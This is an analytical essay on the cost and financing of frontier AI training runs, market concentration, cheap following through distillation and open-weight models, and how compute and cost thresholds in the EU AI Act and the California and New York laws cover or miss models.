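Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The loan terms only partly support this. Investors lent $4.5 billion, 13% of the TPU financing, without Broadcom's protection, and charged 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% on the largest protected portion. The unprotected lenders also get repaid last, so Broadcom's support explains only some of the difference. Still, most of the lending relied on the credit of Anthropic's suppliers, and the arrangement can grow only if those suppliers are willing and able to guarantee more.

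Finances are tightening at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. Epoch AI projected in June 2026 that their combined capital spending would overtake their combined operating cash flow in the third quarter. A panel summary from The Information identifies capital, rather than chips, as the main bottleneck, and cites an estimate of nearly $7 trillion for the data centers the world might need by 2030. The panelists came from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, cloud companies that are smaller than Google or Amazon and probably find borrowing harder. Epoch AI's view and the panel's are compatible, since Epoch AI is writing about the next few years at the leading developers and the panel about the whole industry.

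Epoch AI's study predates the fall in AI shares. On November 5, 2026, the Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5%, and Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, listed financing and the returns on AI spending among investors' worries. Chip stocks lost about a quarter of their value over October and November. Lower share prices don't cancel loans already signed, but they make issuing new shares a more expensive way to raise money, and they may make lenders more cautious about the next round. Companies could still fund a billion-dollar run under these conditions, but they might not be able to fund a plan to triple total computing every year.

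### The price of one run and the price of competing

Cottier and colleagues concluded from their cost trend that "only the most well-funded organizations will be able to finance frontier AI ..." The fuller argument is that when runs cost billions, only a few firms can train such models, everyone else depends on those firms, and a small group with little outside scrutiny shapes the technology.

The first step depends heavily on which bill an outsider would have to pay:

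| Goal | Approximate bill | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Train one model like DeepSeek-V3 | $5.6 million | Cloud-price cost, final run |
| Do research at Z.ai's scale for a year | $216 million | R&D compute |
| Train one model like Grok 4 | $490 million | Cloud-price cost, final run |
| Own the cluster for a run with a $1 billion amortized cost | $20 billion | Acquisition cost, at GPT-4's ratio |
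| Match OpenAI's computing in 2026 | $50 billion | All compute, including serving users |

A bill of $1 billion excludes universities and most startups, but not large companies or governments. For 2026, Amazon planned $200 billion of capital spending, Alphabet up to $185 billion and Meta up to $135 billion (Ma, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains his spending caution*). Each could pay for a billion-dollar run with less than 1% of its planned spending. But money alone isn't enough to compete. At the end of 2025 Meta owned more AI computing than OpenAI rented, though it used much of that computing for advertising and recommendations, and it was still trying to catch up in May 2026.

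The lower rows of the table better explain why there are so few leaders. Amodei told Patel that he expects "three, maybe four" companies, as in cloud computing, because an entrant would need perhaps $100 billion and skills that the incumbents took years to build. Its arrival would also reduce the profits that attracted it. He said this could change if AI systems learn to build AI models themselves, because the skills would then spread. Patel added that AI research already spreads faster than almost any other technology. Even if the skills spread, entrants would still have to pay for the hardware.

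Revenue is already concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic had combined annualized revenue of $105 billion in August 2026, more than half of the generative AI market, according to estimates by You and Bye. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much as those two. Compute is less concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and the five best-equipped developers probably used less than half. In an Epoch AI illustration, which is not a forecast, the top two start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, and their share passes 80% within five years.

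Even the leading developers depend on a few suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft provide Anthropic with computing, own stakes in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic acknowledges that these companies might put their own needs first, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). To reduce its dependence on them, Anthropic is arranging its own data centers, with lease payments of $125.2 billion over five years, which few other developers could afford.

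### How cheaply others can follow

The best-known objection to the concentration argument is based on DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. In its technical report, DeepSeek gave a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This figure covers only the final run. DeepSeek stated that it excludes earlier research and experiments, and it also leaves out the cost of staff and of buying hardware. The 2,048 chips in the cluster would cost about $61 million at $30,000 each. If DeepSeek's final runs took the same share of R&D compute as those of MiniMax or OpenAI, the total computing behind V3 cost between $25 million and $58 million.

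That is still very little, but it roughly fits the existing trend. Better algorithms and hardware together cut the cost of matching a given model about fourfold a year. GPT-4 cost around $80 million to train at cloud prices. By the time V3 came out 21 months later, matching GPT-4 should have cost about $7 million. V3 was the better model, so DeepSeek beat the trend, but by less than a comparison with a billion-dollar run suggests.

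The same rate gives a rough price for staying a fixed distance behind. If the cost of leading grows 2.4-fold a year while the cost of matching an old result falls 4.05-fold, then

Follower's cost ÷ leader's cost = (2.4 × 4.05)^(−lag in years)

A developer one year behind pays about 10% of the leader's price for its final run. One six months behind pays 32%, and one three months behind pays 57%. These figures assume the follower knows the improved methods, which is less likely when leaders keep them secret.

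Distillation makes it even cheaper to follow the leading developers. A developer trains its own model on a strong model's answers, and so benefits from the expensive training run without repeating it. In its January 2025 paper on the R1 reasoning model, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The model scored 47% on a set of competition mathematics problems after reinforcement learning and 72.6% after training on R1's output.

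Open-weight models are now close behind closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, from December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by about six. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in cybersecurity. By the formula, a follower three months behind would spend about $280 million to match a run like Grok 4's, which is more than Z.ai spent on R&D compute in a year. Chinese developers may be getting more from distillation and published research than the formula allows for. Their models may also be further behind than benchmark scores suggest.

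Defenders of the concentration argument can reply that a follower needs someone else to pay for the first version and can't distill a model that the developer keeps inside the company. They can add that a real competitor also has to pay for experiments and for serving users, which costs billions. But Z.ai's whole R&D compute bill was about 2.4% of what OpenAI projected for 2025, which weakens the point about experiments. An open-weight developer also doesn't have to serve everyone, because anyone with suitable chips can run the model. Still, the reply explains the gap in revenue, and why followers that catch up on benchmarks haven't become businesses of the same size.

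Followers that can match a model at lower cost are a bigger threat to the investment argument. Dubach's main objection to Amodei is that a $10 billion model may never earn its return if an open alternative matches it six months later. In the earlier example, a model that lost all its customers after three months would recover only $450 million of its $1 billion cost. Anthropic's 2026 revenue suggests customers don't leave that quickly. Amodei's explanation is that models differ in ways buyers care about, even within coding, and a developer that keeps releasing better models is also harder for followers to match.

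### Oversight and public computing

If only a few companies train frontier models, a few people decide how those models behave. At Anthropic, a special class of shares leaves control largely with seven cofounders. Outside researchers have trouble checking such decisions because they can't train comparable models themselves. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, a 2024 paper by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, found that academic-only teams had become less common in research that needs a lot of computing, especially on large general-purpose models. The paper warned that influential models would get less independent scrutiny, and recommended publicly funded computing for research on safety and on how models work internally.

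In January 2023 a US task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, a shared computing service for researchers, at $2.6 billion over six years. That is about $433 million a year, less than the rental cost of Grok 4's final run and roughly three days of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. A public program of that size could not lead the field, but it could pay for twice the R&D compute that Z.ai used, enough for serious experiments and perhaps for a capable model some way behind the frontier.

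Open-weight models weaken the case for public training runs, since researchers can already examine a strong model without paying to train it. But they usually can't see its training data or repeat the run with one thing changed, and public computing would let them do both on smaller models. More chips would not help outsiders study the most capable closed models. They can do that only if the developer gives them access or a law requires it, and a government would have only a few companies to deal with.

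## Cost and compute thresholds in AI regulation

Regulators are interested in very large training runs partly because few developers can pay for them. Several laws assign safety duties to developers based on the size or cost of their runs. Most use a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which these duties apply.

### The argument for targeting the largest runs

Supporters of cost and compute thresholds expect dangerous capabilities to appear first in the largest runs. Only a few developers can afford such runs, which need big clusters that outsiders can detect. Regulators can therefore place duties on those developers and exempt everyone else.

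In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend this argument in detail, following work by Anderljung and colleagues (2023) and Sastry and colleagues (2024). Their first premise, based on scaling laws, is that models trained with more compute are usually more capable. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails while many people depend on it. Both relationships are inexact, and they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk.

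The main advantage of a compute threshold is that it is practical to apply. A developer can estimate a run's FLOP before training starts, but can't test a model's abilities until the model exists. A cloud company can also confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or model design. Caputo (2025) summarizes the argument that regulators who track computing resources can roughly predict how capable the next models will be and prepare for them.

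CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* points out that the most compute-intensive models cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a rule aimed at them automatically exempts smaller developers.

### How legislators set the line

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first American threshold in October 2023. It required developers to notify the government of training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

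California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have covered models that both took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. They would also have needed a written safety protocol, a way to shut the model down and a yearly outside audit. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

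The dollar test was a late amendment to SB 1047. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), it was added in response to critics who expected training runs of 10^26 operations to become affordable for many companies. The bill's supporters used the test to reassure startups, promising in *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?* that only "an extremely small set of AI developers" would have duties under the bill.

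*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the state's next attempt and became law in September 2025 without a cost test. It requires anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to publish a transparency report on release and to report critical safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including that of affiliates, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

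New York replaced a cost threshold with a revenue threshold in its RAISE Act. The version that legislators first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), applied to developers that had trained a model above 10^26 operations and $100 million, and had spent over $100 million in total on training such models. When calculating cost, it counted only the "final training run", at published cloud prices. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and uses California's $500 million revenue threshold instead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes this threshold as identical to the one in California's SB 53, and consistency between the states was evidently the main reason for the change. Revenue is also easier to check, because it already appears in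 a company's accounts and nobody has to decide which chip-hours belonged to which run.

The European Union set its threshold ten times lower. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and poses systemic risk. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Developers of models classified as posing systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

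The table converts each FLOP line into a cloud-price cost at $2 per H100-hour and 35% utilization.

| Law | Trigger | Price of the FLOP line |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | about $16 million |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10^26 FLOP and a $100 million cost | about $160 million |
| RAISE Act, first version | 10^26 FLOP and a $100 million cost | about $160 million |
| SB 53 and final RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP, with further duties above $500 million in revenue | about $160 million |

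These prices are rough. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) puts a 10^25 FLOP run at tens of millions of euros, while Heim and Koessler put it at $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run at $70 million. Heim and Koessler assume that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, and their figures imply a very high utilization of about 72% in 16-bit arithmetic. SB 1047 would have covered a model trained with just over 10^26 FLOP if the run cost $160 million, but not if it cost $70 million.

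### Where a billion-dollar run falls

A training run that costs $1 billion at cloud prices uses about 6×10^26 FLOP, six times the American threshold of 10^26 and sixty times the European threshold of 10^25. Even with expensive chips and poor utilization in pretraining, it would reach 1.8×10^26 FLOP. Its compute could fall below 10^26 FLOP only if nearly all of the run were very inefficient reinforcement learning. At $2 per chip-hour, utilization would have to be under 5.6% for that to happen.

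The laws therefore apply well before a run costs $1 billion, and they will apply to more models as computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The first model above that threshold was xAI's Grok 3, in February 2025.

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 | By 2030 |
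|---|---|---|
| Conservative | about 10 | 61 |
| Median | about 30 | 235 |
| Aggressive | about 80 | 528 |

The median scenario assumes that the compute of the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year. The largest known run dates from July 2025, so the lower scenarios now look more plausible than when Epoch AI published them, unless developers are hiding larger runs. But the projection leaves out models that aren't notable, and it counts a base model and its post-trained versions only once. A regulator that counts each version separately would have many more models to review.

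The number of models above a compute threshold matters because regulators have few people. The EU unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP is lower than the American one, so more models cross it.

### How fixed lines drift

A fixed dollar threshold allows more computing every year. If hardware improves by 38% a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues use, $100 million buys five times as many FLOP after five years. A fixed FLOP threshold applies to cheaper training runs over time, because the price of 10^26 FLOP falls from $160 million to about $32 million over the same period.

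SB 1047 combined the two thresholds, covering only models that exceeded both 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in training costs. If 10^26 FLOP cost $160 million at first, it would cost less than $100 million after about 18 months. From then on, the cost threshold would have exempted some models above 10^26 FLOP, and larger ones each year. Inside Global Tech notes that a state agency could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but not the cost threshold, which rose with inflation. Lowering the compute threshold would not have brought the exempted models back under the law, because they would still have been below the cost threshold.

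Better algorithms are a bigger problem because they reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability. If that compute falls threefold a year, a capability that first takes 10^26 FLOP takes less than 10^25 about 25 months later. If hardware also gets cheaper, a capability that first costs $1 billion costs less than $100 million after about 20 months. A threshold can therefore cover the first model with a dangerous capability but miss later models that also have it.

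Heim and Koessler reply that this is gradual progress, not evasion. With the algorithms available at any given time, a developer that cuts compute to avoid the law also gets a weaker model. Leading developers use the better algorithms on large runs, so the most capable models tend to stay above the threshold. This argument holds for new dangers, but it holds for old ones only if society has used the intervening two years to build defenses. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is just as dangerous if it costs less to train. California's legislators recognized this in the findings of SB 53, where they wrote that models from smaller companies may later pose catastrophic risks and require more legislation.

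### What a count of training compute misses

Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining because fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. Legislators chose a broader count, and with hindsight they were right. Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that, by mid-2025, observers thought post-training took 10–20% of a model's training compute, and many expected the share to grow. SB 53 and the final RAISE Act count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The European count also includes compute used to generate synthetic data, as PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains.

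Even the broader count can miss important models. OpenAI built its reasoning model o1 on GPT-4o, which took at most 5×10^25 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimate. Unless reinforcement learning took at least as much again, o1 was below the American threshold, though probably above the European one. The smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, yet Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it almost certain that SB 1047 would not have covered it. These models also improve when they get more computing time to answer a question, which no count of training compute includes. Caputo concludes that rules built on pretraining lose much of their basis as developers turn to other methods.

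Distillation creates a similar gap. The first RAISE Act covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation run cost more than $5 million, but the amended definitions have no such clause. In the EU, the original model's compute counts toward the distilled model's total, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). That rule is easy to apply when a company distills its own model, but much harder when a rival has trained on answers from a model whose FLOP count is secret.

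The compute threshold is looser for companies that modify someone else's model. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes an indicative test: such a company takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For an open-weight model that took 6×10^26 FLOP, a third is 2×10^26, or about $320 million at cloud prices. Hardly anyone would spend that much on a modification, and a far cheaper one could remove the model's safeguards.

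Developers also have some choice in which costs they count toward a run. Suppose one spends $90 million on pretraining, $30 million on reinforcement learning and $40 million on generating synthetic data. If "final training run" means pretraining alone, the model falls below a $100 million threshold. Including reinforcement learning raises the cost to $120 million, and including the synthetic data as well raises it to $160 million. Both dollar tests let the developer assess the cost, provided the assessment was reasonable. A FLOP test avoids disputes over rental prices but not over which computing counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask, for example, whether a developer should count a failed stretch of training that it had to repeat, or the computing a deployed model uses if it keeps learning from its users.

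### Thresholds as a first filter

Defenders accept many of these objections but want to use thresholds for less than critics assume. Heim and Koessler argue that passing a compute threshold should lead to notification, model evaluations and a risk assessment, and that the results should determine which safeguards the developer needs. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) likewise recommends against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute. Under this approach, catching some harmless models is acceptable because the burden on their developers is modest, but a dangerous model below the threshold would not trigger these checks.

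The other defense is regular updating. The European Commission has to amend its threshold when needed to reflect better algorithms and hardware. Its page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists the 10^25 FLOP threshold as under review, but it was still in the law in July 2026. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions in SB 53 every year, beginning by January 1, 2027, though only legislators can adopt them.

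Deciding whether to raise or lower a threshold is harder than changing it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because weaker hardware can now produce the same capability. Falling prices and growing numbers of models are reasons to raise it. A regulator that wants to monitor only frontier models could set the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run. In Epoch AI's median scenario, that threshold would cover 11 new models in 2030. This would keep the regulator's work manageable, but the threshold would stop covering older capabilities even faster than a fixed one does.

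### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies. Their trigger is $1 billion of spending on advanced AI research and development in a calendar year, though they stress that the amount is only an illustration. They compare AI developers with banks, whose products change constantly and can become dangerous when something goes wrong inside the firm, whereas a drug changes little after approval, so regulators can judge it as a product.

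Some dangers of AI development have little to do with the size of any single model. A foreign government might steal a valuable algorithm, an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor for misbehavior, or a developer might run hundreds of small models together, each below the compute threshold. Rules that apply to the whole company could cover all of these cases.

A trigger based on a company's R&D spending also avoids much of the problem with counting only final training runs. Based on the shares Denain and Wu found, a company that spends $1 billion a year on R&D compute puts only about $100 million to $230 million into final runs. If it trains several models, none may reach 10^26 FLOP, even though its research could be as risky as that of a competitor with one large run. OpenAI and Anthropic each spent more than $1 billion on R&D compute alone in 2025. MiniMax and Z.ai would fall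 far below that amount.

That exemption appeals because it keeps regulation away from startups, but its biggest weakness is that it also leaves out open-weight developers that follow the leaders cheaply. Accounting disputes also remain. A company that buys a $2 billion cluster could report the whole price as this year's spending or spread it over the chips' useful life, and a company like Google has to divide staff and hardware costs between AI research and everything else.

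SB 53 and the final RAISE Act are a compromise. They cover any developer that does a large training run and place more duties on those with higher revenue. Many of the duties concern the company's conduct, including its internal use of models. The revenue threshold also leaves a gap, because a well-funded startup could train a billion-dollar model before earning $500 million a year. It would have to report incidents but not publish a safety framework.

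### Whether a few developers are easier to coordinate

High training costs limit the number of developers, which some people see as an advantage because a handful should be able to agree on safety measures more easily than hundreds could. In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down and asked for an antitrust waiver so that developers could coordinate on safety (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). His request supports the idea only in part, because antitrust law is meant to prevent agreements among a few dominant competitors.

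*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, charges that each of the three leading developers weakened or worked around its own voluntary safety commitments within two years. The companies made those commitments separately, so their record doesn't show that a joint agreement would fail, but it suggests that one would need outside enforcement, because each company would be under the same competitive pressure to break it.

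Governments can clearly reach a small group of developers more easily. ARI (2026) reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models, using criteria it had not specified. Doing that with hundreds of developers would be much harder. But officials exercise this control without a published standard that a developer could follow or a court could check, and it is little evidence of whether companies would cooperate on their own.

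Coordination among the leaders also has limited value if others can follow quickly. Raschka estimates that the best open-weight model is about three months behind, so a Chinese developer could catch up roughly three months into a pause by the American leaders. Followers might slow down too if they depend on the leaders' published methods and model outputs. If they didn't slow down, a longer pause would have to include them, and their training runs cost far less than $1 billion.
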